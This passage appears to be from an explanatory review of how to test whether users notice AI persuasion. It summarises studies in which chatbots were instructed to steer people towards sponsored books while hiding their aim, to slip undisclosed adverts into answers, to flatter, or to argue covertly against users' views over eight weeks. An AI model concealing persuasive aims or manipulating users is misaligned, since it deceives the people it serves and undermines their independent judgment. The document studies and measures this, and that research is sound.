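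Step 6 covers that possibility. Suppose the confident version raised belief by 4 points on average, and the people who read it estimate that the plain version would have left them 1 point lower. As a group, they are aware of about a quarter of the effect. The tester can also show both versions to people who took no part in the experiment and ask them to guess how much the difference in wording changed belief. If these outsiders guess as accurately as the participants, the participants may be relying on a general theory about confident wording, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect, rather than on anything they observed in themselves.

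### Why a control group needs the same questions

Some people will report bias in any answer from an AI, so the share of users who report bias is not the same as the share who noticed the influence. Suppose 30% of users say a persuasive assistant was biased, and 25% of a control group, who read the plain version, say the same. The 25% is the *false alarm rate*, the share of people who report influence when there was none.

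Signal detection theory provides a measure of how well the reports distinguish the two versions, called *sensitivity* or d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of people with the persuasive version who report bias, and z(p) is the value below which a proportion p of a standard normal distribution falls. Here z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.25) is −0.67, so d′ is −0.52 − (−0.67) = 0.15. A d′ of 0 would mean that people report bias equally often with both versions. For d′ to reach 1 with the same false alarm rate, about 63% of people with the persuasive version would have to report bias.

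We could also assume that some people really noticed the influence and that the rest reported bias as often as the control group did. In that case, only 0.05/0.75, or about 7%, noticed it. This estimate is uncertain because, with 500 people in each group, the five-point difference has a margin of error of about 5.5 points and could easily be due to chance. A tester would need about 1,250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

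General suspicion can raise both the hit rate and the false alarm rate without making people better at detecting influence. If a news story about manipulative chatbots raised the hit rate to 50% and the false alarm rate to 45%, d′ would be 0.13, slightly lower than before, even though half of the users exposed to influence would now say they noticed it. For the same reason, the finding that roughly three quarters of people called a biased writing assistant's suggestions reasonable and balanced would be more informative if compared with the figure for an unbiased assistant.

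The measure assumes that both groups need equally strong signs of bias before they report it. This is reasonable when only the wording of the answer differs between them, but less so when one group has also received a warning.

### The trap of selecting "unaware" users

Some of the people who say they noticed nothing will have noticed the influence. If researchers select this group after the answers are in and find that its beliefs moved, that doesn't show that the influence worked without awareness.

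Suppose a confident tone affects only people who notice it, perhaps because they take it as a sign of expertise. Of 1,000 people, 500 notice it and move 6 points, and the other 500 don't move. On the awareness question, 30% of those who noticed say they didn't, and 20% of those who didn't notice say they did.

| | Say they noticed | Say they did not notice |
|---|---|---|
| 500 who noticed and moved 6 points | 350 | 150 |
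| 500 who did not notice and did not move | 100 | 400 |

The "unaware" group contains 550 people, and their average movement is 150 × 6 / 550, or about 1.6 points. A researcher would report this as a covert effect, even though no one was influenced without noticing.

*Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) shows that this is another case of regression to the mean. Many of the lowest awareness scores are low partly by chance, so the people who got them are more aware than they seem. Shanks simulated 200 people for whom a single underlying variable determined both awareness and performance, so that nobody could perform above chance without some awareness. The average performance score was 101 overall and still 64 among those who scored zero or below on awareness. Shanks points out that if the awareness test were no better than a coin toss, the "unaware" half would show the full effect.

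He also tested the explanation on real data, from an experiment in which 40 people searched for a letter in displays that sometimes repeated. They responded faster to the repeated displays. In an awareness test afterwards, they had to say which quarter of the screen hid the letter, and 14 of them did no better than guessing in the first half of the test. If these 14 had known nothing, they should have done equally badly in the second half. Instead, nine improved, two got worse, and their average rose by 8 percentage points.

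Selection can also hide a covert effect. If people who notice a confident tone resist it, any who end up in the "unaware" group will make the effect on that group look smaller. Selection also undoes random assignment, because people who deny noticing anything may differ from the control group in attention, trust or interest in the subject.

Researchers dispute how much post hoc selection distorts results, though both sides agree that it does. Shanks reanalysed an experiment by Sklar and others that seemed to show unconscious arithmetic. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021) replied in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing* that he overestimates the distortion, and that regression to the mean can't account for such effects. *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* is a rejoinder to them, and Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer call the practice a "sampling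 fallacy" in *Functional dissociations vs. post-hoc selection*. The size of the distortion depends on how noisy the awareness measure is, and a single yes-or-no question about an assistant is likely to be very noisy.

### Designs that avoid the trap

Shanks recommends two independent measures of awareness, one to select the group and another to check it. Participants could read 20 answers and complete a forced choice after each. The tester would select people who scored at chance on the odd-numbered answers, then check their scores on the even-numbered ones. If they still scored at chance and the confident tone still moved their beliefs, that would be much better evidence that the tone influenced them without their being aware of it.

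It's better still to keep all the participants and weaken the cue, for instance by changing one phrase per answer instead of five, until participants as a group can't tell which version they read. If the weaker cue still changes beliefs, the effect doesn't depend on recognising the wording. However, a small study may miss awareness that exists. Shanks describes a pooled analysis of 67 learning experiments, all of which had found no significant awareness. Together they showed a small but reliable amount, which the average experiment had only about a 20% chance of detecting. A tester needs around 1,070 people, each making one forced choice, to establish that their scores are within 3 percentage points of chance.

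A third design uses every participant's data to estimate how large the effect would be at zero awareness. Each participant reads many answers in both tones, so the tester can calculate how much the confident tone moved that person and how well they recognised it. The tester then fits a regression line that predicts the effect from the awareness score, and the line's value at a score of zero is the estimate. Greenwald and others used this regression method with 1,431 people in 1995 and found evidence of subliminal perception.

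But noise in the awareness scores flattens the line, which raises the estimate at zero. Suppose the true effect is zero at zero awareness and rises by 6 points for each unit of awareness (measured as d′). If average awareness is 0.5, the average effect is 3 points. The *reliability* of the scores is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between people. If reliability is 0.6, the measured slope will be 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, and the estimated effect at zero awareness will be 3 − 3.6 × 0.5 = 1.2 points instead of zero. In the experiment that Shanks reanalysed, the correlation between the two halves of the awareness test was only 0.37. If reliability were that low, the estimate at zero awareness would be about 1.9 points.

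A tester who knows the reliability can correct for this by dividing the measured slope by it, which gives 3.6/0.6 = 6 and an effect of zero at zero awareness. More elaborate models estimate the reliability and the effect together. All of them make assumptions that a report should state:

- Repeated awareness scores contain independent errors, so that the agreement between them reveals the reliability.
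- These errors are unrelated to errors in the measured belief change.
- The relationship is a straight line all the way down to zero.
- A score of zero means that the person was unaware of the thing in question, such as the tone, and not just unable to remember it.

Even if all of this holds, the result describes people who happened not to notice the influence. It doesn't show what would happen if the tester made the same people aware of it, because people who notice it on their own may differ in other ways that affect how easily they change their minds.

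### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports one of the largest tests of whether people notice an assistant steering them. In two experiments, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. Of the books they saw, software randomly marked a fifth as sponsored, so these were no better suited to them than the rest.

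The study had five groups of about 400 people each. The first used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot based on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or the Chinese models DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. The second group's chatbot also placed sponsored books first but did nothing else to promote them. The researchers instructed the third group's chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The fourth group also had a persuasive chatbot, but the researchers warned people that it would promote some books and labeled each of those books "Sponsored". They instructed the fifth group's chatbot to persuade people subtly, without letting them notice.

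Afterwards, participants answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked, from a list of every book they had seen, the ones they thought had been favoured. The detection score is the share of those picks that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Accuracy among those who reported bias | Detection score |
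|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot that concealed its aim | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books, compared with the search page. The chat format made little difference by itself, since the chatbot that only placed sponsored books first did not reliably increase that rate. The five models did not differ reliably from one another.

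People also seemed to value the books they had been steered towards. When the researchers offered them a dollar instead of the book, 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable differences between groups. After learning which books were sponsored, a net 5% or so of people in each persuasion group switched from the book to the money.

#### What the false alarm rate was

When the chatbot concealed its aim, the detection score, which combines noticing bias with naming the right books, fell below 10%. The share of people who reported bias was higher, at 14.6%.

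No group used a chatbot that treated all the books alike, so the experiments don't provide an actual false alarm rate. The closest figures are the 10.7% and 11.7% from the groups in which sponsored books appeared first but weren't otherwise promoted. d′ is about 0.48 for the openly persuasive chatbot and 0.19 for the one that concealed its aim, relative to the chatbot group with neutral descriptions. The second value corresponds to a difference of 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It also comes from comparing groups that the researchers recruited in separate experiments a couple of weeks apart.

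The follow-up question, which asked people who reported bias to pick out the sponsored books, gives clearer evidence. Random picks would be right about 20% of the time. Accuracy in the search group was close to that, so most of its reports were probably false alarms. Accuracy in the concealed group was 68%, so many of its reports must have come from people who had noticed the steering. If those who noticed named only sponsored books and the others guessed, about 9% of the concealed group noticed, compared with 17% of the group with the openly persuasive chatbot. On this estimate, the low detection scores are roughly accurate.

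However, Salvi and colleagues asked only people who had reported bias which books the chatbot had favoured. Asking everyone would have shown whether people who reported no bias could still pick out the promoted books. Some of them may have noticed the chatbot's enthusiasm for one book without thinking of it as bias.

#### What the labels did

Everyone in the labelled group was shown a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, yet about 60% said they had noticed no bias. Some may have skipped the warning, but most probably didn't. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't take them into account when judging the chatbot's advice. Others may have considered a labelled promotion ordinary advertising rather than bias. People who said they noticed no bias may therefore still have been aware of the promotion.

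With labels and warnings, 55.5% of people chose sponsored books, compared with 61.2% without them. This 5.7-point difference was not statistically significant, but the interval runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so the labels may have helped noticeably. Even with labels, the rate clearly stayed far above the rate for the search page. After the researchers explained the experiment, people who had seen labels gave up their books about as often as people who had not. This is consistent with the labels not having made people realise how the chatbot was persuading them.

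#### How the chatbots steered people

The chatbots' behaviour helps explain why people missed the influence. Their descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books and used more confident language. The chatbots praised the sponsored books and tied them to the user's tastes, but described the others flatly or with caveats. They rarely made outright false claims. When they were instructed to hide the persuasion, the difference in length shrank to 29 words and the difference in confident language more than halved.

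How the chatbots described the other books predicted people's choices better than how much they praised the sponsored ones. Someone looking for a sales pitch could easily overlook this, because a caveat about another book sounds like honest advice. But the chatbots chose their tactics in response to each person, so these associations don't prove which tactics worked. The descriptions also differed in both content and tone, so the experiment shows how much a persuasive assistant can influence choices overall, but not how much its tone contributes.

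### Adverts inside ordinary answers

In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) describe a smaller experiment on everyday tasks. The 179 participants didn't know that the study was about advertising. They used an ordinary chatbot, one that worked undisclosed adverts into its answers, or one that labelled its sponsored suggestions. When someone asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, the chatbot with adverts would recommend a particular calorie-tracking app.

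Tang and Shin report that the adverts influenced people's choices and that most participants didn't recognise the manipulation. Half of those who received "sponsored and disclosed ads" said they had noticed no advertising language. The article doesn't include the number of people who thought they had seen advertising from the ordinary chatbot, so there is no false alarm rate. A 50% hit rate would give a d′ of about 0.67 if a quarter of them thought so, and about 1.64 if only 5% did.

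The adverts made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse on many tasks, yet many users preferred its answers and found them friendlier and more helpful. Many participants said the AI had affected their decisions, and some said they had "outsourced" their decisions to it. An awareness check that asked only whether the chatbot had influenced them would have counted these participants as aware, even if they did not know it was advertising to them.

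## Telling users about the influence to see whether it weakens

Awareness questions show what users noticed on their own, but not whether noticing made any difference. To find out, a tester can give a random half of users a written warning before the conversation that the assistant may try to sway them, or a written description of the cue, and then compare how far beliefs move in each half.

### What to compare

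A notice can make users resist everything in an answer, including its arguments. The tester must also vary the tone to find out whether the notice specifically weakens the effect of a confident tone. The table shows invented belief shifts on a 100-point scale, including two possible results for users who get the notice.

| | Plain tone | Confident tone | Effect of tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 6 | 10 | 4 |
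| Notice, tone loses its effect | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Notice, users resist everything | 3 | 7 | 4 |

A tester who used only the confident version would see a drop of 4 points in one case and 3 in the other, and might conclude both times that the tone's effect had depended on users not noticing it. If belief change has a standard deviation of 20 points, a test needs about 785 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the complete loss of a 4-point tone effect. The recent trials vary the notice but not the cue, so they mostly show how much notices weaken AI persuasion as a whole.

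If the effect of the tone shrinks once users are told about it, it probably depended at least partly on users not noticing it. But some users may only be reporting less change, because they have just read that the assistant is manipulative and don't want to look gullible. Researchers can check for this by having users make a real choice instead of relying only on what they report. They can also show some users an equally alarming but irrelevant notice, for example about data privacy, to see how much of the drop comes from general suspicion.

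If the notice doesn't weaken the influence, the result is harder to interpret. Users may have skipped the notice, already known what it told them, or understood it but been unable to correct for the influence. The tester should afterwards ask both the users who were given the notice and those who weren't what they had read about the assistant and how manipulative it seemed. If the notice changed users' view of the assistant but their beliefs moved as far as they did without it, the influence probably didn't depend on users being unaware of it.

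A notice could make the assistant more persuasive if users take the admission as a sign of honesty or associate AI with expertise. Asking users to rate the assistant's honesty and expertise would help distinguish these two explanations. The tester can also vary whether the assistant or the researchers give the notice, because a warning from the researchers is no evidence that the assistant is honest.

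### Persuasion knowledge and forewarning

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. People use this *persuasion knowledge* to decide how to respond when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. On this model, telling users about an assistant's influence should matter most when they learn something new about its aims or methods.

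Psychologists have tested warnings since the 1960s, mostly with speeches and written messages. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined 17 studies in which people received a message that opposed their views, some after a warning. Warned people agreed with the message 0.38 standard deviations less than unwarned people. The effect was about the same whether the warning revealed the intent to persuade, the position the message would take, or both.

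Resisting persuasion after a warning seems to take effort. In six experiments that varied how much the topic mattered to people, warnings reduced agreement by 0.92 standard deviations when it mattered a lot and by almost nothing when it didn't. In three experiments, two of them among those six, warnings had no reliable effect when people did an unrelated task between the warning and the message. Wood and Quinn conclude that warned people defend their views by thinking of counterarguments. If so, notices will help least when users are only half reading, which is when peripheral cues should have the most influence. So even if a notice fails with uninterested users, they might have been swayed less if they had thought about the message.

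In 20 studies, warnings had the opposite effect on people who gave their opinion before the message arrived, moving them 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they were about to hear. The shift was larger when they expected an expert and absent when they expected a peer. Wood and Quinn think people agree in advance so that they won't feel gullible if the message persuades them. The shift mostly disappeared when researchers said the message had been cancelled. A tester should therefore record users' beliefs before showing the notice, because the notice itself may change them.

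### Labels that name the source

The simplest way to notify users is to label the text as AI-generated. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and others saw no label. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0).

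Many participants learned something new from the label. Nearly 95% of those who saw it believed it, whereas only 31% of the group without a label thought an AI had written the message. But the label also described the AI as an expert, which could have offset any distrust of machines.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label in live conversations. Each of the 1,500 British participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5.6 that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one, and the analysis ruled out a difference of more than 3.7 points either way. Almost everyone remembered the label, but 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so few could have learned anything new from the label.

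Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. These results suggest that such a notice will do little to reduce persuasion in a chat. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) offers the explanation that a source label identifies the type of source but gives no evidence about the content.

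Asking people what they think of labelled text is a poor substitute for measuring whether it changed their beliefs. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they were labelled as AI-written. In another experiment, the label made the source seem less competent but didn't affect whether people intended to use its advice.

### Warnings about intent

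Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed another group the same label, a warning that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion, and part of the chatbot's instructions, including the order not to reveal that goal. Support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. Compared with people who saw only the label, these participants rated the chatbot 0.62 points more manipulative and reported 0.49 points more counterarguing, both on seven-point scales. People therefore noticed the warning and responded much as research on forewarning would predict. Some of the warning's effect may have come from learning that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal, which could put people off even if its arguments were good.

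A less specific warning can also work. Reed Orchinik and David Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. People discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. The warning said that language models can sound confident, can have motives beyond giving accurate information, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take.

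Together, the warnings reduced attitude change by an estimated 48%, with an interval from 37% to 59%. Naming the model's side made no detectable difference. The 48% is an average of the percentage reductions in 32 comparisons. In points, the warnings reduced attitude change by an average of 2.06, while the average change without a warning was 8.42, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. But the models usually argued against people's initial views, so some of the change without a warning was probably regression to the mean. Warnings can't prevent that part, so the share of real persuasion they removed may be larger than either estimate.

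The notice also mentions a motive, a confident tone and selective emphasis together, so the experiments can't show which of these helped. Someone testing for tone would need a notice that mentions only tone.

In other settings, disclosure made no reliable difference to people discussing conspiracy theories, choosing sponsored books or writing with a biased assistant. The conspiracy result was too imprecise to rule out that disclosure halved the influence. The type of question may also matter. Orchinik and Rand point out that their political issues had reasonable arguments on both sides, which gives a warned person more to argue back with than someone who hears an unfamiliar fact about an assassination.

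Timing may matter too. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with an AI whose replies included flattery, brand promotion and other manipulative tactics. Simple warnings, shown when software detected a tactic, reduced the rate at which people followed the AI's steering from 71.7% to 53.7%. Explaining the tactics beforehand did not reliably reduce it. With about 30 people per group, the experiment is too small to establish that warnings during the conversation work better than explanations beforehand.

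The simple warnings also didn't increase reported awareness, and 80% of participants across the experiment flagged no manipulative replies. Warnings can apparently change what people do without making them better at identifying the influence. A tester who sees a smaller belief shift after a notice should therefore measure awareness too, instead of assuming it rose.

### Warnings about bias and flattery

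In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who believed a common economic misconception, such as that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen. ChatGPT argued for the view most academic economists hold. Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources opposed to their party. A stronger version of this warning also described political donations and statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. Another group read only that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced.

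When people saw no notice, their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Warnings of bias against their party made that fall 23% smaller, or 28% smaller in the stronger version. The general notice had no detectable effect, and given the margin of error, it is unlikely to have reduced the fall by more than about a sixth.

This notice and Orchinik and Rand's general warning both mention bias, but only one of them worked, most likely because it described a motive, while the other described a flaw that developers try to correct. Users who suspect a motive can look for what the model has left out, whereas a warning about accidental errors may give them no reason to doubt a particular argument. The experiments also used different topics and measures, so a direct comparison would need both notices in one trial.

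*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to pointing out a peripheral cue to users. The 2,610 participants each discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as justified. A banner stayed on the screen throughout. One version said only that the chatbot was an AI. A second said that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

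The warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less and see it as slightly less objective, but did not reliably change how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. People had clearly noticed the warnings, so this is fairly good evidence that they can know about flattery and still be influenced by it. A modest benefit is still possible, since the interval for the simpler warning includes a reduction of up to 0.19 standard deviations in people's belief that they were in the right.

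The warnings didn't make people feel less understood or validated, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through those feelings. They also suggest that people may think such warnings apply to other people, not to them. Another possible reason is that a flattering assistant takes the user's side. A person warned about a political chatbot can resist it by keeping their opinion, but someone flattered about a quarrel has to look for reasons they were wrong. The studies of resistance that Wood and Quinn combined all used messages that opposed people's views, so their results may not extend to flattery. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that their warning worked differently for people who already supported the policy, but those people had less at stake than someone defending their own behaviour.

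### Whether warnings weaken sound arguments too

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the warnings made people more resistant to arguments that economists would mostly endorse. ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful in every group. Without a notice, 34.4% of participants completely gave up their misconception, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning. In the transcripts, people given the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, which suggests that they weren't ignoring it. Thinking harder didn't help them, because they used the extra effort to defend a mistaken belief.

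Other evidence suggests that warnings can be indiscriminate. Wood and Quinn found no significant relationship between the strength of a message's arguments and how much a warning reduced agreement, although 17 studies are too few to settle the question. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims those images illustrated. The labels also made people doubt true claims with labelled images and accept more false claims with human-made images.

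*Inoculation*, which trains people to recognise particular tactics, may be more selective than telling them to distrust a source. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation improved discernment without causing general distrust. Most of that research used static media, so the findings may not carry over to conversations.

Users can reasonably give accurate arguments somewhat less weight, because a one-sided selection of facts is weaker evidence than it seems. A warning that makes accurate arguments less persuasive may therefore still work. It should be judged by whether users get better at telling sound arguments from misleading ones. Suppose people without a warning shift their views by 10 points after a sound argument and 6 after a misleading one. A warning that cuts these shifts to 5 and 1 has only made people more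 sceptical, because the gap is still 4 points. If it instead cuts them to 9 and 2, the gap grows to 7 points, so people are better at telling the arguments apart.

Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's trust in AI after their warning; the estimated drop was 0.8 points out of 100. This suggests that a brief warning needn't make people distrust AI in general. But they didn't compare sound arguments with misleading ones, and they don't establish how such warnings would affect accurate or socially beneficial persuasion.

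## Testing for hidden persuasion in ordinary use

In nearly all experiments so far, researchers recruited people to use an assistant and usually told them what to discuss. This is a good way to measure how a slanted or confident answer affects readers, but it is less informative about people who mostly use an assistant for recipes and spreadsheets and only occasionally ask about something they have opinions on.

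Experiments that pay people to have a single conversation with a chatbot can overstate an assistant's influence because every participant hears the message. In ordinary use, few people bring up any given political topic, and people notice an assistant that keeps raising it. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and news outlets soon reported it. These experiments can also understate the influence because participants talk to a chatbot they have never used before, whereas an assistant in ordinary use is familiar, may remember earlier conversations and can repeat a message for weeks.

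### An eight-week field experiment

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion under more natural conditions. They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it; 4,423 enrolled. Participants who already used AI could bring a document from their usual assistant describing their preferences.

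For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use the assistant for tasks such as planning trips, so that they would get used to it. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks:

- The stealth group (1,422 people) had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of *universal basic income*, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally.
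- The control group (1,106 people) had the same assistant without the instruction.
- The overt group (632 people) also had the ordinary assistant. In the final survey, they then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

In the final survey, the first two groups chatted about autumn instead. Everyone answered three questions about basic income before and after this last conversation, so the same survey could measure both kinds of persuasion.

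The researchers chose basic income as the topic to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Many Americans have no firm opinion on it, politicians of both parties have supported similar ideas, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money.

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the assistant's side (95% interval) | 0.034 SD (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
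| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, towards the assistant's side | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Higher rating for "trying to persuade me" | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Higher rating for "felt biased" | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

One conversation of open persuasion moved opinions about ten times as far as eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The effect of the hidden persuasion was only just statistically significant in a preregistered one-sided test. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no reliable effect and no sign of one building up.

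The two effects aren't fully comparable, because the researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while someone in the stealth group might have last heard an argument about basic income a month before the survey. Among participants who had a conversation in the 24 hours before the survey that offered an opening for the subject, the stealth effect was 0.099 SD. The researchers picked out this small subgroup after the trial, but the result suggests that fading accounts for some of the gap. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. The trial therefore can't show how long the overt effect lasted either.

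### How many people heard the message

The researchers expected almost everyone in the stealth group to encounter the subject of basic income. After five weeks, only a third had. To give the subject more chances to come up, the researchers added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, in all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had taken part in at least one conversation where the assistant mentioned basic income.

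The 0.034 SD figure is an *intention-to-treat effect*, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not people received it. It is the right estimate of what a company would achieve by changing its assistant's instructions. But the average includes many people who never heard the argument, so it doesn't show how persuasive the argument was to those who did.

Comparing people who heard the argument with people who didn't would be misleading, because those who discuss jobs and taxes with an assistant may differ in other ways. The *complier average causal effect* avoids this problem. It is the estimated effect on people who received the treatment because they were assigned to it. Among those who answered the final survey, assignment to the stealth group raised the share who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the other people in the group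 didn't change their views at all, the whole average effect must have come from this 51%:

0.034 = 0.51 × effect on compliers + 0.49 × 0

effect on compliers = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

Velez and colleagues report 0.068 because they used unrounded figures. The interval runs from 0.000 to 0.136. The calculation requires two assumptions besides random assignment.

The *exclusion restriction* is the assumption that assignment affected opinions only through conversations in which the assistant argued its side. This may not be exactly true, because in some conversations the assistant mentioned basic income without clearly arguing its assigned side. If those mentions also moved people in the intended direction, 0.068 is too high, because some of the effect came from people the calculation treats as unaffected.

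*Monotonicity* is the assumption that the instruction didn't prevent anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard. This is very plausible here, since fewer than 1% of people with the ordinary assistant heard such an argument.

The complier effect shows that the small result came more from a weak message, together with any fading, than from low exposure. If the stealth arguments had been as persuasive as the overt conversation, reaching only 51% of people would have roughly halved the average effect, from 0.36 to about 0.18 SD. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. In a typical stealth conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

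#### Whether more exposure had more effect

Velez and colleagues also tested whether people who heard more arguments changed their views more. They couldn't just count each person's conversations, for the same reason they couldn't compare people who heard the argument with people who didn't. Instead, they replayed each participant's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction switched on, to predict how often the assistant would find an opening to make the argument. The third of people with the most predicted openings later heard an average of 1.87 arguments, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. People with more predicted openings were no more persuaded. The estimated effect changed by −0.003 SD for each standard deviation of predicted exposure, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.038.

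This is only weak evidence that repetition doesn't matter. The stealth group heard about 1.2 arguments per person, so if every argument had the same effect, each would have moved people by about 0.028 SD. People with the most openings would then have moved about 0.03 SD further than people with the fewest, or roughly 0.014 SD for each standard deviation of predicted exposure. That slope is well inside the interval. The trial can rule out a steep rise with exposure, but it couldn't have detected a proportional one.

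### What users noticed

The stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and slightly more intent on persuading them than the control group did. The differences were similarly small for the chatbot that concealed its aim of selling sponsored books.

They are still larger than the change in opinions. For each standard deviation of opinion change, the stealth assistant raised the "trying to persuade me" rating by almost four standard deviations, and the overt chatbot raised it by a little over four. So hiding the persuasion seems to have reduced its effect and its detection by about the same proportion. This comparison is rough because the stealth assistant's effect on opinions is so uncertain.

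Participants may also have been more alert than ordinary users, because the consent form mentioned possible exposure to persuasive information and a weekly survey asked all of them about basic income. The ratings don't show whether people whose opinions moved were aware of it.

The stealth group was also less willing to keep using the assistant and to recommend it (0.113 SD lower on each), though its members sent about as many messages as other participants and trusted the assistant as much. Velez and colleagues argue that this is a commercial obstacle to covert persuasion, because a company that pushed harder would lose users. The study may have understated that loss because it paid participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

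### A slanted answer to a question people did ask

A test on the same platform before the main experiment helps separate the effect of a slanted answer from the difficulty of finding a chance to give one. In the third week, the researchers paid 4,423 participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, a hidden instruction told the assistant to present social media's benefits for mental health and not to volunteer the harms. For the other half, the assistant gave both sides.

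This is emphasis framing with guaranteed exposure. It moved opinions by 0.17 SD towards the favourable side, about two and a half times the complier effect for basic income. The effect fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and to 0.03 SD, no longer statistically significant, by the end of the trial. One belief lasted longer than the rest. Eight weeks after the first measurement, people who had received the one-sided account were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. The researchers hadn't registered this test in advance, but it suggests that an assistant can have a moderate effect when someone wants an answer and the assistant chooses what to leave out.

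### The dispute over laboratory effects

Researchers disagree about how much the large effects found in controlled experiments matter outside them. Sceptics mostly argue that persuaders can't get people's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person must receive a message as well as accept it. According to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But they also found traditional methods much easier to scale up.

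Researchers who have found large effects in the laboratory share some of this caution. They think sustained, information-dense conversations may be the most persuasive kind and also the hardest to achieve in the real world, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*. Politics is also a small part of what people discuss with assistants. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude during one week in September 2026.

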